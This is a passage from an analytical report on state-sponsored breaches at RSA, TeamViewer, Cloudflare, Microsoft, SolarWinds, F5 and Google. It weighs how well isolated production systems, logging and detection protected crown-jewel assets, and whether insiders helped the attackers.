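According to Virus Bulletin's (2011) summary of RSA's own account, the hackers got in by emailing particular employees a spreadsheet disguised as a recruitment plan. The file used a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player to install a program that gave the hackers control of the computer. They gained higher privileges, reached more valuable machines and sent password-protected archives to an outside server they had also broken into. In Cybereason's *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 2*, Curry adds that the hackers first broke into a recruitment partner that had weaker security and regularly exchanged spreadsheets with RSA.

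RSA had not physically disconnected the stolen data. In *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, Alexander (2012), then head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that hackers had penetrated the internal network that stored RSA's authentication data. An RSA employee noticed unusual data leaving the company's servers and shut down production to stop it, which could not have happened if the only way to take the data out had been to carry it on a disc.

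David Castignola, a former RSA sales executive, told Cybereason that one of RSA's tools was supposed to block outgoing encrypted data, but that the hackers had corrupted it. Neither Castignola nor Alexander says which machines connected the seed store to the internet, so it is unclear whether the hackers had to get past any other barrier.

Some people thought RSA should never have kept the seeds on a connected computer. Kenneth Weiss, who developed the technology behind SecurID, said in SecureIDNews' *RSA breach threatens trust in one-time passcodes* that executives used to propose this every few years, and that he always told them it was unnecessary and very risky. Bellovin understood why a company might be tempted to keep a backup of its customers' secrets, but argued that it should be kept offline. RSA needed the seeds to make the fobs, and customers needed copies for their servers, so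 even an offline store would have required some way to move them. After the theft, RSA said it had strengthened its processes for making and delivering SecurID, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Breach* (2011).

RSA first assured customers that the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on any of them. In June 2011 its executive chairman, Art Coviello, admitted that hackers had used the information in an attempted attack on the defense company Lockheed Martin (IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011)). RSA offered new fobs to customers whose main concern was protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens* treats the offer as an admission that the earlier assurance was not entirely accurate.

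Lockheed Martin fought off the attack, and RSA knew of no other customer that hackers had attacked with the stolen data as of eight months after the theft. But Alexander told senators that intruders had breached the systems of some SecurID users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft. The Defense Department replaced all its fobs and saw no related intrusions.

Curry has since claimed that the theft was "probably a non-event". The data was encrypted, and the hackers had copied only about half of it when the employee interrupted them. They attacked RSA again five weeks later and failed because the company had still not reconnected its systems. RSA at first assumed they wanted the other half of the data. By October it had found evidence that they had probably come back for the decryption key, which suggested they had never had it.

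If the hackers could not read the data, it is unclear how they used it against Lockheed Martin or made the counterfeit credentials that Alexander described. Coviello's admission also damaged RSA, and Alexander presumably had access to classified intelligence. Curry, by contrast, was speaking ten years later, on a podcast made by Curry's current employer, about a theft that had happened on Curry's watch. The hackers probably did get usable seeds, though perhaps not for every customer.

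Alexander blamed China for the theft, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). RSA said in October 2011 that two groups had worked together, one drawing attention while the other got into the system (Silicon UK's *RSA Says SecurID Was Hacked By A ‘Nation State’*). Curry agrees that both groups came from one country but says the more skilled group had hacked the other, which would make them rivals. RSA later separated different kinds of data more strictly, as IT Pro reported from the company's 2012 conference.

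### TeamViewer's separate networks

TeamViewer makes remote-access software. Hackers who took over its production systems might have been able to reach its customers' computers, so those systems were a much better target than its email.

On June 26, 2024, TeamViewer's security team noticed suspicious activity in an ordinary employee's account. TeamViewer (2024) attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that had broken into Microsoft's corporate systems the previous November. The security company NCC Group and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organizations share information about attacks, had named the group before TeamViewer did, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TeamViewer Attacked by Russian Based Cybercriminals* (2024).

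The hackers copied the staff directory, which contained names, work contact details and encrypted passwords for the corporate network. TeamViewer says they did not touch its products, the platform that connects users' computers, or any customer data. It credits keeping the servers, networks and accounts for these systems separate from those of its offices. The stolen passwords should therefore not have worked in production, even if the hackers had decrypted them, unless an employee had used the same password in both places.

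Separation may have done less to protect TeamViewer's production systems than the company suggests. TeamViewer says that it detected the attack on the day it happened and that its staff blocked the hackers immediately, but it doesn't say whether the hackers tried to get into production. If they spent their few hours copying the staff directory, the barrier was hardly tested, and quick detection may have mattered more.

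Health-ISAC also told its members that Midnight Blizzard was "actively exploiting Teamviewer" and advised them to check their records for unusual remote connections (SiliconANGLE (2024)). The hackers may have got further than TeamViewer knew, or they may have been using its ordinary software to control computers at organizations they had already broken into, which would not require access to TeamViewer's own systems. The alert cited only a "trusted intelligence partner", so it is weak evidence against TeamViewer's account.

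### Cloudflare's source code

The hackers who broke into Cloudflare in November 2023 tried much harder to get into production. Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Its crown jewels include control of that network and the keys used to prove a website is genuine.

The month before, the hackers had stolen a set of Cloudflare's credentials from Okta, whose login service Cloudflare used. Cloudflare intended to replace them all, but Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed four, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed nothing was using them. The four belonged to programs and automated services, so the hackers didn't have to deceive anyone at Cloudflare.

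On November 14 the hackers began testing the credentials. They could not get in through Cloudflare's Okta login or its customer dashboard, but they did get into an Amazon cloud account that ran Cloudflare's app marketplace. That account had no connection to the global network or to customer data. The next day they got into Cloudflare's Atlassian server, which held its internal wiki, bug database and source code.

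The intruders searched Cloudflare's wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. They also read 36 of more than two million entries in the bug database, including some about bypassing multifactor authentication and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On November 16 they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could still get in if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one.

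On November 22 the hackers installed a program that gave them continuous control of the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source code repositories and made archives of 76. Almost all of the 76 concerned subjects such as backups, remote access, the login system and the management of the global network. Cloudflare could not confirm that the archives had left the server, but assumed they had. A few of the archives contained encrypted passwords or keys, which Cloudflare replaced.

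Cloudflare's logs showed that the hackers also used the Atlassian server to try to reach the company's network configuration, its alerts, and the systems that built and released its software. All of these attempts failed. The hackers may have come closest at a new data center in São Paulo, where Cloudflare had not enforced one of its access rules. They tried to get into a server that controlled equipment there, but still failed.

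Prince and colleagues credit Cloudflare's access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys with limiting the intrusion. The hackers could send requests from the Atlassian server toward more valuable systems, but they lacked the credentials or hardware keys those systems required. Because none of these defenses is an air gap, most companies could copy them without disconnecting anything, which makes the case more useful as evidence.

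Cloudflare calls the Atlassian server a production system, the only one that the hackers reached with the stolen credentials. But a server for documents, bug reports and source code is closer to what other companies would count as a corporate or development system, so Cloudflare's wording is not evidence that its live network failed to keep the hackers out.

Cloudflare argued that its source code was less valuable than that of companies whose customers install their software, and that it had already published much of it. It worried more about passwords or flaws in the code. That argument is reasonable up to a point, but the hackers evidently thought the code was worth having, and they chose the parts most useful for another attempt on the network. Cloudflare believed, partly from discussions with other companies and officials, that the hackers worked for a government, but it did not say which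 one.

### Comparing the environments

The table shows where each asset was and what stood in the hackers' way. The results rely largely on what the companies reported.

| Case | What the hackers took or controlled | Where it was | Main barrier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Login source code, very likely | Development | Employee access to the code system | Code copied; no sign that they got the login keys |
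| APT1's industrial victims | Designs, email, passwords | Mostly corporate | Passwords, in many cases | Copied |
| RSA, 2011 | SecurID seeds, probably | Internal network | Encryption and a filter on outgoing data | About half copied |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Control of the Orion build | Development | Employee logins | Backdoor sent to customers |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Parts of Azure, Intune and Exchange code | Development | Account permissions | Code copied but not changed; no evidence of access to production |
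| Microsoft signing key | A key for consumer logins | Production, and perhaps elsewhere | Dedicated accounts and workstations | Stolen by an unknown route |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Email, secrets and some access to code | Corporate and development | A separate test tenant | Crossed; no evidence of access to customer-facing systems |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | BIG-IP code and records of flaws | Development and engineering notes | Not disclosed | Copied; no evidence of changes to the product |
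| LastPass, 2022 | Encrypted customer vaults | Cloud backups | Keys available to four engineers | Copied |
| 3CX, 2022–2023 | Control of the app build | Development | VPN login | Backdoor sent to customers |
| Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | Control of the live website | Production | A second factor every 12 hours | Website changed; Bybit robbed |
| TeamViewer, 2024 | Staff directory and encrypted passwords | Corporate | Separate servers, networks and accounts | Production reportedly untouched |
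| Cloudflare, 2023 | Internal documents and 76 code repositories | Corporate and development | Access controls, firewalls and hardware keys | Attempts on the live network failed |

Isolated production systems often kept hackers out, though not always. Microsoft reported two intrusions in which hackers did not reach production, and TeamViewer and Cloudflare reported one each. In all four, the hackers still got email, source code or staff data from less protected systems.

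This is partly because many more people need email and source code than need to log in to a live server. Companies can therefore limit production access to a small group and require a hardware key for each login. The systems that held were those an attacker could not enter with an ordinary employee's access.

Luck and careful handling of credentials may also explain some of the results. Isolating production systems does little good if attackers can find working credentials for them elsewhere. The hackers who copied Microsoft's code in 2020 might have entered production if they had found a working password in it, but Microsoft says it ran automated checks to keep such secrets out. Cloudflare did have secrets in its code, but had encrypted them.

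Safe{Wallet} is the clearest exception, because the hackers needed only one developer's session to change the live website. At LastPass, the hackers took backups of the customer vaults, so they did not need to reach the live ones.

The pattern also offers limited reassurance because some companies' crown jewels are in development systems. At SolarWinds and 3CX, the hackers changed the product during its build, so even perfect isolation of the live servers would not have stopped them. F5's list of unfixed flaws was valuable wherever F5 kept it. Isolating production protects a login key much better than it protects source code, and an AI developer needs its model weights in both development and production.

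The Cloudflare intrusion is the best evidence that isolation can stop capable hackers who are trying to get through it. The hackers had more than a week and controlled an internal server, and the logs recorded their failed attempts. In the other three cases, it is harder to tell whether the hackers were unable to get into production or didn't seriously try.

### What "no evidence of access" is worth

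A company's statement that it found no evidence of access is informative only if access would have left a trace and the company still had that trace when it looked. Many of the BRICKSTORM victims no longer had the logs from when the hackers arrived.

Cloudflare's statement does well on this test because the company could list systems that the hackers had tried and failed to enter, which shows that it was recording attempts on those systems. Even so, it worried that it had overlooked something, and its precautions suggest that it was not sure of its logs. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network. It also returned the equipment in São Paulo to the manufacturers, and although they found nothing, it replaced the equipment.

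TeamViewer's statements are harder to judge because the company published neither the logs it had examined nor a list of failed attempts. On June 27 it said there was no evidence that the hackers had affected production. By July 4 its investigation had made it confident enough to say that they had not.

Another problem is that the companies are reporting on themselves. RSA's assurance of March 2011 held for less than three months. Microsoft said in January 2024 that it had no evidence of access to its source code, but by March it had found some. Customers could be misled even if neither company lied, because a company makes its first statement after an intrusion when it knows least and has the most reason to reassure people.

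A company can also benefit from reporting good news. In its second-quarter 2024 results, TeamViewer (2024) told investors that the attack had "successfully demonstrated" that its spending on security was paying off. That may be true, but it is an odd claim given that the company was rebuilding its whole corporate network.

Outside investigations give the victims' accounts some support. CrowdStrike examined Cloudflare's systems separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Microsoft helped TeamViewer investigate, and knew the hackers well because it was still dealing with its own intrusion by the same group. But the victims brought in both firms, and the public has to rely on the victims' descriptions of what the firms found.

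Cloudflare's claim that the hackers did not breach its live network is very likely correct. The company published a timeline of their movements and admitted that it had overlooked four stolen credentials and failed to enforce a rule in São Paulo. Volunteering these embarrassing details makes the rest of its account more credible. TeamViewer's similar claim is probably correct too, but less certain.

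### Why the Microsoft key is the hardest case

Microsoft says it kept its signing systems in an isolated environment, and few of the other victims describe anything as strict. The theft of its signing key should therefore have been the best test of isolation, but nobody knows whether the hackers breached that environment to get the key.

If the hackers broke into Microsoft's signing environment itself, strong isolation failed against a remote attack, and the other companies that reported their production systems held would seem more likely to have been lucky. Microsoft found no sign of such a break-in, but it no longer had all the logs needed to rule one out.

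If instead someone at Microsoft moved a copy of the key to the corporate network by mistake, as the company suspects, the barrier around the isolated environment may have kept the hackers out. They would have found the key outside it, much as the LastPass hackers found customer vaults in a backup. The remedy would then be to control what leaves the environment, since stronger defenses against entry would have made no difference.

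A mistaken transfer of the key to Microsoft's corporate network is more plausible than a break-in at the signing systems, because the hackers are known to have got into that network. But Microsoft has no record of the key ever being there.

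## How long intruders stayed and who found them

Other victims besides Microsoft also lacked the logs they needed, often because the hackers had been inside for longer than the company kept its records. A long stay also gives hackers more time to look for what they want, though some needed very little time.

### What dwell time measures

Dwell time ends when someone detects an intrusion, so it excludes the time needed to remove the intruder. The State Department detected the hackers in its email on June 15, 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that they got into six more of its accounts between June 21 and June 24.

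Investigators usually summarize how long a group of intrusions lasted with a mean or a median. If five break-ins lasted 4, 6, 14, 120 and 700 days, the mean is about 169 days and the median, the middle value, is 14 days. The median would still be 14 days if the longest break-in had lasted 7,000 days.

Both figures leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed. If a sixth company has had hackers in its network for 900 days without knowing it, including that case would raise the median to 67 days and the mean to about 291. Undetected intrusions are probably longer than average, so leaving them out makes both figures too low.

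Expired logs have a similar effect. If the company with the 700-day intrusion had kept logs for only 90 days, and had no other evidence, it would date the break-in to 90 days before discovery. The mean would fall from 169 days to 47. The median would stay at 14, because 90 is still above it. But in a group of mostly long intrusions, expired logs can lower the median too.

The figures also miss many short intrusions, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call in the outside investigators who compile them. This gap matters most for ordinary crime, while the missing long intrusions probably matter more for spies, who try to stay hidden.

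Dates of first access often move earlier as investigators learn more. SolarWinds moved its date from September 2019 back to January 2019, which added about eight months to the estimated dwell time. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that June 21, 2023, was the date the hackers took the department's data, but logs later showed that they had been reading it since June 6.

### The main cases

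In the table, "reported" means that the date comes from unnamed sources.

| Case | First known access | Detection | Interval | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2008 or earlier (reported) | Mid-December 2009 | At least a year (reported) | Google |
| APT1's victims | Varied; often uncertain | Varied | Average access of 356 days; longest at least 1,764 | Not given |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | December 12, 2020 | At least 23 months | A customer, FireEye |
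| FireEye | 2020; month uncertain | Late November 2020 | Several months | FireEye |
| Microsoft source code | Unknown; first file viewed in late November 2020 | December 2020 | Unknown | Microsoft |
| Microsoft signing key, theft | Unknown; perhaps April to August 2021 | June 26, 2023 | Unknown; perhaps 22 to 26 months | Microsoft, after a customer's report |
| Microsoft signing key, use on email | May 15, 2023, or earlier | June 15, 2023 | At least 31 days | A customer, the State Department |
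| Microsoft executives' email | Late November 2023 | January 12, 2024 | About seven weeks | Microsoft |
| F5 | Late 2023 (reported) | August 9, 2025 | About 20 months (reported) | Not disclosed |

Mandiant's APT1 figures measure how long the hackers kept their access, which could include time after the victim had found them, so they are not strictly dwell times. The average covers only 91 of the 141 victims, because in the others the hackers were still active or Mandiant didn't know when they had last been there. Leaving out the ongoing intrusions probably lowered the average. Mandiant also warns that many of its start dates are too late because electronic evidence disappears.

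The signing key has two rows in the table because the hackers may have had it for two years before anyone saw them use it. The email thefts may have begun before May 15, but the hackers set up the first known server for the operation only days before that date, which suggests the thefts did not start much earlier.

F5 itself did not say how long the hackers had been in its development environment, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). The 20-month figure therefore depends on what F5 representatives reportedly told customers.

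Customers detected two of the most damaging intrusions, the hijacking of SolarWinds' build system and the use of a Microsoft signing key. This may be because hackers benefit from a build system or a signing key mainly by using it against the company's customers, who then have a chance to notice. A thief can study stolen source code in private, so the company has to catch the theft itself or hope that someone traces a later attack back to the theft.

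Most organizations the SolarWinds hackers entered did not find the intrusion themselves. WIRED reported that the hackers had been in their networks for four to nine months when FireEye exposed the campaign. Mandia told Congress that these victims "had no idea they had been compromised" until the police or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, told them.

### Why the general median misleads about spies

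Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the company in 2025. The median dwell time for all intrusions was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies by hiding who they are, each had a median of 122 days.

Ransomware explains much of the difference in dwell time between spies and other intruders. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them, which reveals their presence. If a gang does this after five days, its dwell time is five days, however poor the victim's security is.

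| Who first revealed the intrusion | All intrusions, 2025 | Ransomware only |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organization | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

If the break-ins of 4 and 6 days in the invented example were ransomware attacks, then leaving them out would raise the median from 14 days to 120 for the remaining three. The median would rise even though no one had become slower at catching spies.

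Ransomware can't have made up much more than a third of Mandiant's cases, because attackers revealed 44% of ransomware cases but only 14% of all cases. Other criminals also tend to work quickly. Mandiant found that when one group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time to the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 14-day figure, including its recent rise, is therefore of little use to a company worried about state hackers. Mandiant's report attributes the rise mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases it handled. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, instead suggests in the post *M-Trends 2026* that attackers are getting better at avoiding detection. The report's explanation has more direct support, since espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant saw. A change in the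 mix of cases can raise the median even if every kind of attacker stays as long as before.

The share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, but these figures cover both criminals and spies. If ransomware cases are excluded, outsiders would have found between 34% and about 43% of the rest, depending on how common ransomware was. According to a summary of the findings on longform.social, intruders stayed a median of 25 days when an outsider reported the intrusion and nine days when the victim found it.

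The BRICKSTORM hackers, who probably broke into F5, stayed much longer than most spies. Mandiant puts their mean stay at 393 days. That isn't directly comparable with the espionage median of 122 days, because a few very long intrusions could have raised the mean. It is closer to APT1's average of 356 days, but the APT1 figure measures how long the hackers had access, while the BRICKSTORM figure measures time to detection. Because of this difference, the two averages don't show whether companies have become better at finding Chinese spies since 2013.

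Even the espionage median may be too low. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. A victim with no older evidence would record a year-long intrusion as lasting at most 90 days, which would put that case below the median instead of above it.

The SolarWinds and F5 hackers stayed unusually long compared with the median of 122 days. Microsoft caught the Russian hackers in its executives' email in less than half the median time, and the State Department reported the use of the stolen key even sooner. The theft of the key itself may have gone unnoticed for longer than any of these intrusions except the longest ones by APT1.

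### Whether the hackers needed so long

The SolarWinds breach is the best evidence that a long stay can help hackers reach a crown jewel. The company found that the hackers had studied its systems for at least nine months before their test run on its Orion product, and the real backdoor took them about four more months. If SolarWinds had found them in the summer of 2019, it could have removed them before they touched Orion.

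The nine months of research may have been more than the job required. The hackers had no sign that anyone was looking for them, so they could work slowly and carefully. They might have moved faster if they had expected to lose their access.

Other hackers worked much faster. The raid on Google's login code reportedly took less than two days, though it may have followed a year of exploring. The LastPass hackers, using information from an earlier intrusion, took eight days to get from an engineer's home computer to the contents of the work vault.

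Some hackers stay because their targets keep producing new material to steal. APT1 was not active every day of its longest intrusion, but Mandiant found that in the vast majority of cases it kept stealing for as long as it had access. Executives keep receiving email, so a spy who has read the old messages still has a reason to come back. But hackers need to steal a signing key only once, unless the company replaces it.

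Intruders can also wait to avoid getting caught, as the hackers at F5 may have done. If they did, most of their 20 months inside is not evidence of how hard the source code was to find.

Hackers who steal money have less control over when the victim notices than those who copy data. The hackers who took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop robbed Bybit 17 days later, in a theft too large to miss. If they had wanted only to copy Safe's code, they might have stayed for months, and the case would look more like F5's.

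Dwell time is an upper limit on how long hackers took to find an asset, if the start date is right. The long averages show that a company can't count on intruders running out of time. But cutting dwell time from a year to a month would not necessarily protect something as small as a signing key, which hackers can copy in seconds once they reach it.

### Which alerts and logs exposed the hackers

The alerts that exposed the SolarWinds hackers at FireEye and the use of a stolen Microsoft key against the State Department could easily have been false alarms, so each discovery depended on someone checking the alert.

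The Justice Department had an earlier chance to expose the SolarWinds hackers. According to WIRED, the department noticed in late May 2020 that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. Schneier points out in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* that the department did not realize what it had found.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other organizations whose email the hackers stole using Microsoft's key had paid for the MailItemsAccessed log, which the State Department used to detect the theft. CISA reproduced the hackers' method of downloading email and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. The other victims could therefore have detected the theft too, if they had had the log and known what to look for.

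After criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to offer better logging at no extra cost, according to CIO Dive. But the State Department's rule drew on three years of experience with strange activity in its mailboxes, so organizations without that experience may now have the logs and still not notice an intrusion.

Similar records helped Microsoft catch the Russian hackers in January 2024. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) explains that the company found their activity by reviewing its audit logs and its records of Exchange Web Services, which lets applications read and manage mailboxes. The company also relied on what it already knew about the group. Login records would have been less useful in either case, because the hackers who had the signing key used tokens that looked genuine, and the Russians read email through applications that had permission to open it.

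Companies can turn some of this expertise into routine monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* lists several warning signs from the Russian intrusion that automatic alarms could detect. One is an application with broad permissions that reads many people's email. Another is a rise in an application's requests to Exchange Web Services soon after someone changes its credentials. A legitimate backup program might do the same things, so these alarms would still produce false positives.

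Routine defenses can catch state hackers too, not only exceptional staff like those at FireEye and the State Department. Those two cases became famous partly because the hackers had already got past everyone else's routine defenses. TeamViewer says it noticed suspicious activity on the day the Russian hackers attacked, and intrusions that end so quickly attract much less attention. Better routine checks might also have caught the use of the stolen Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the attack without a customer's help if it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way its own systems made them.

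Kutscher notes that the appliances where the BRICKSTORM hackers hid have little storage, so investigators often find few traces of the intrusion. Mandiant advises companies to copy logs from such devices to a central store immediately, before an intruder can delete them, and to set up an alert for when a device unexpectedly stops sending logs.

Companies also need to keep those logs for longer. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers keep records of access to customers' data for at least six months by default. Six months of records would have covered the whole period in which hackers are known to have used Microsoft's key, but less than half of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, so the record of how those intruders got in would still have been gone.

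## Whether an insider helped

A company that no longer has the records of how hackers got in can't rule out that someone inside helped them. Public accounts mention a search for an insider who willingly helped at only two of the companies in these cases, Google and Microsoft. For the others, the best evidence is the route the hackers took. If investigators can trace it from the internet to the asset, and an outsider could have taken every step, the hackers didn't need an accomplice.

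The hackers might still have had an insider. An employee could have told them whom to target, or opened a malicious file on purpose and then claimed to have been tricked. But the same attack would have worked on an honest employee, so it didn't require an insider.

### How well each case excludes an insider

| Case | Known route | Main gap | How well it excludes an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | Disguised program, developer's laptop, stolen sessions, live website | The hackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history | Very well |
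| 3CX, 2022–2023 | Infected trading program, employee's computer, VPN, build servers | Nobody has explained why the employee wanted the program | Very well |
| FireEye, 2020 | Orion update, then FireEye's network | Few public details of the steps from there to the tools | Very well |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Guessed password, test application, executives' email | No full account of how the hackers went on to source code | Very well for the email, less well for the code |
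| LastPass, 2022 | Engineer's home computer, work vault, backups | Unknown route into the MacBook that the hackers used first | Well |
| Google, 2009 | Chat message, developers' computers, code repository | Much of the route comes from one unnamed source | Fairly well |
| APT1's victims | Usually phishing | Few published routes for particular victims | Fairly well |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | Exposed BIG-IP device, reportedly | F5 has not confirmed it | Partly |
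| Microsoft signing key | None | A search for an insider found nothing, but many logs were gone | Partly |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Three possible ways in | The company confirmed none of them and does not mention an insider | Weakly |
| Microsoft source code, 2020 | Internal accounts | Microsoft has not said how the hackers took them over | Weakly |

Safe{Wallet} and 3CX are the strongest cases overall, because investigators could trace how state hackers took control of a crown jewel. Both attacks were North Korean, though, and both did their damage by changing a website or a product. The theft from Google is still the best evidence that a state copied a secret crown jewel without an insider, even though the public knows less about it. LastPass's vaults were also a crown jewel, but the thieves may have been ordinary criminals.

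The hackers' difficulties also suggest that no insider helped them. At Safe{Wallet}, they tried and failed to register their own device for login codes, so they had to keep taking fresh tokens from the developer's laptop. A developer who was helping them could probably have completed the registration. The LastPass hackers had to record an engineer's typing to get a password that a willing engineer could have told them. An accomplice might want the theft to look like a break-in, but staging it in these ways would have been very elaborate.

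### Google's inquiry into its staff in China

On January 18, 2010, six days after Google announced the attack, Reuters reported that the company was investigating whether employees in China had helped. In the story, which the Independent ran as *Google probing possible inside help on attack* (2010), two unnamed people familiar with the situation said that the hackers had targeted people with access to specific parts of Google's network, and that staff in the China office might have made this easier. Local media reported that Google had cut some employees off from its internal networks, put some on leave and transferred others to other offices in the region.

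The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, similarly reported that some of Google's roughly 700 employees in China had lost their network access while the inquiry lasted, according to AFP's *Google suspects hacking by China staff* (2010). AFP added that it was unclear whether Google had found any evidence against these employees.

The reports differed on how seriously Google suspected its staff. *Google investigates China staff over cyber attack* (Branigan, 2010) described the inquiry as probably a routine part of the investigation. MediaPost's *Google Considers Attacks On Network An Inside Job* cited a source who said that suspicion had grown late the previous week. But MediaPost also gave a more innocent reason for the lockout, that Google wanted to run tests. Disconnecting an office where hackers had taken over computers would make sense even if everyone who worked there was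 honest.

Google declined to discuss the inquiry at the time and does not appear to have published its result. In its January statement, Google wrote that it had decided to stop censoring its search results "without the knowledge or involvement of our employees in China". That remark does not address whether anyone inside the company helped the hackers.

The best account of what Google found came eleven years later, in a book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who interviewed Heather Adkins and Adkins's boss, Eric Grosse. An excerpt, Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, describes how investigators at Google's offices around the world asked employees in December 2009 why their devices had opened particular files. By the end of the day, Perlroth writes, "it was clear that this was no insider". Mandiant, which Google had called in, then found that several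 employees in Beijing had clicked a link in the same three-word chat message. Markoff's source had mentioned only one message to one employee, but in both accounts the hackers tricked Google staff.

If Google had ruled out an insider in December, it is odd that it was still checking its China office in January. The two inquiries may have had different aims. The December interviews established that outsiders were controlling employees' computers, but they could not show whether someone in Beijing had given the hackers the names of the right developers. Security analysts told Reuters that the attack was sophisticated because the hackers knew whom to target. The hackers could have found those names in Google's internal directory, but that possibility doesn't rule out an informant.

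An accomplice in Beijing probably could not have copied the login code directly. Google let engineers in its other offices work on its production code but kept it from those in China, according to an excerpt from Steven Levy's book *In the Plex* in Fortune (2011). At most, an accomplice there could have supplied a way into the network or some useful information, both of which the hackers could get without an insider.

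Help from an insider at Google seems unlikely. The January reports are good evidence that Google looked for an insider, but none of them says it found one.

### Microsoft's search for an insider

Microsoft also looked for an insider after its signing key was stolen, and for signs that someone had connected an outside device to the corporate network. It found no evidence of an insider and told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it still considered one unlikely. However, it did not know how the key was stolen, so it could not check its findings against a known route.

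That finding deserves little weight because Microsoft no longer had all the logs it needed from 2021, and it would have been even harder to reconstruct who handled a key in 2016. The board reports Microsoft's conclusion but does not say that anyone else repeated the investigation.

The long wait before the key's first known use is also weak evidence against an early theft. The key could not open business mailboxes until 2022, so someone who had copied it in 2016 would have had less reason to use it before then.

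The hackers' behavior after they lost use of the key is more informative. They tried to make new tokens with it, failed, and went back to phishing. An accomplice who still had access to Microsoft's signing systems might have been able to give them another key. Their return to phishing therefore makes help from a current employee less likely, but not help from someone who had copied one key and left.

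Microsoft's other explanations, such as the crash-dump theory, don't require an insider, but the company could not confirm any of them. The case is therefore poor evidence that the hackers got the key without inside help.

### Cases that blur the line

North Korean operatives who get remote jobs under false identities count as willing insiders, because they have authorized access and knowingly work for the attacker. But the state doesn't have to persuade anyone to betray an employer, since the operative was working for it from the start. The operative may also do the whole job from another country, as a hacker would. A company that worries only about the loyalty of its existing staff could miss such an operative. Defenses against stolen passwords don't help much, since the company itself gives the operative a login and perhaps a hardware key. Careful checks on new hires would help more.

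The North Korean group Jade Sleet runs fake interviews in which the hackers instead pose as the employer. An engineer who runs their coding exercise is a deceived employee.

In 2026 the Russian group Cold Relic, also known as ColdRiver, posed as an employee of an organization it had already hacked. American authorities have linked the group to Russia's Federal Security Service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026) describes how it uses one break-in to start others. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the hackers took over an administrator's account at an American organization and downloaded its entire cloud drive and staff directories. They stayed for several months and regained access even after the organization changed its passwords.

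The hackers then used what they had stolen to impersonate one of the organization's employees. They wrote to someone at a second American organization through an encrypted messaging app and made conversation before sending malicious links. The links led to documents related to the conversation, but also captured the target's Microsoft login details and tokens. The hackers used these to download a large amount of data from the target's cloud storage.

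The target didn't know who was writing, since the message would have looked like it came from a trusted contact, and the real employee had no part in it. This was therefore a remote intrusion without an insider. Google named neither organization, and the group usually goes after officials, defense contractors and nonprofits, so the case is weak evidence about the theft of technology firms' crown jewels.

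Hackers can also pretend to work for the victim's employer. Glab, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a group, UNC6692, that posed as IT helpdesk staff and persuaded a victim to accept a Microsoft Teams chat invitation from an outside account. An investigator who heard only that "someone from IT" had asked for access might suspect an innocent colleague.

A real colleague can also help a thief without knowing it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer named Ding with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, as reported in Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if Ding was there, when Ding was in China. That employee misled Google, but may have thought they were only covering for an absence, not helping with a theft.

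Ding was a willing insider by any definition. According to OffSeq's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing AI Secrets for China Startup*, from May 2022 to April 2023 he stole the designs of Google's AI chips and the software that manages its computing clusters. He copied the material into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding already had an employee's access, while the Aurora hackers needed a zero-day and a chain of other people's computers to steal from Google.

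### Whether remote theft is possible, and whether it is usual

Google has therefore lost valuable secrets both to remote hackers and to an employee. The claim that a state can steal a crown-jewel asset remotely is much weaker than the claim that it usually does so, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

To see how little it takes to support the weaker claim, suppose that there are five cases in which hackers certainly got a crown jewel, and that each has a 30% chance of a hidden insider. These numbers are invented, and 30% is deliberately high. If the cases are independent, the chance that all five had an insider is

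0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243,

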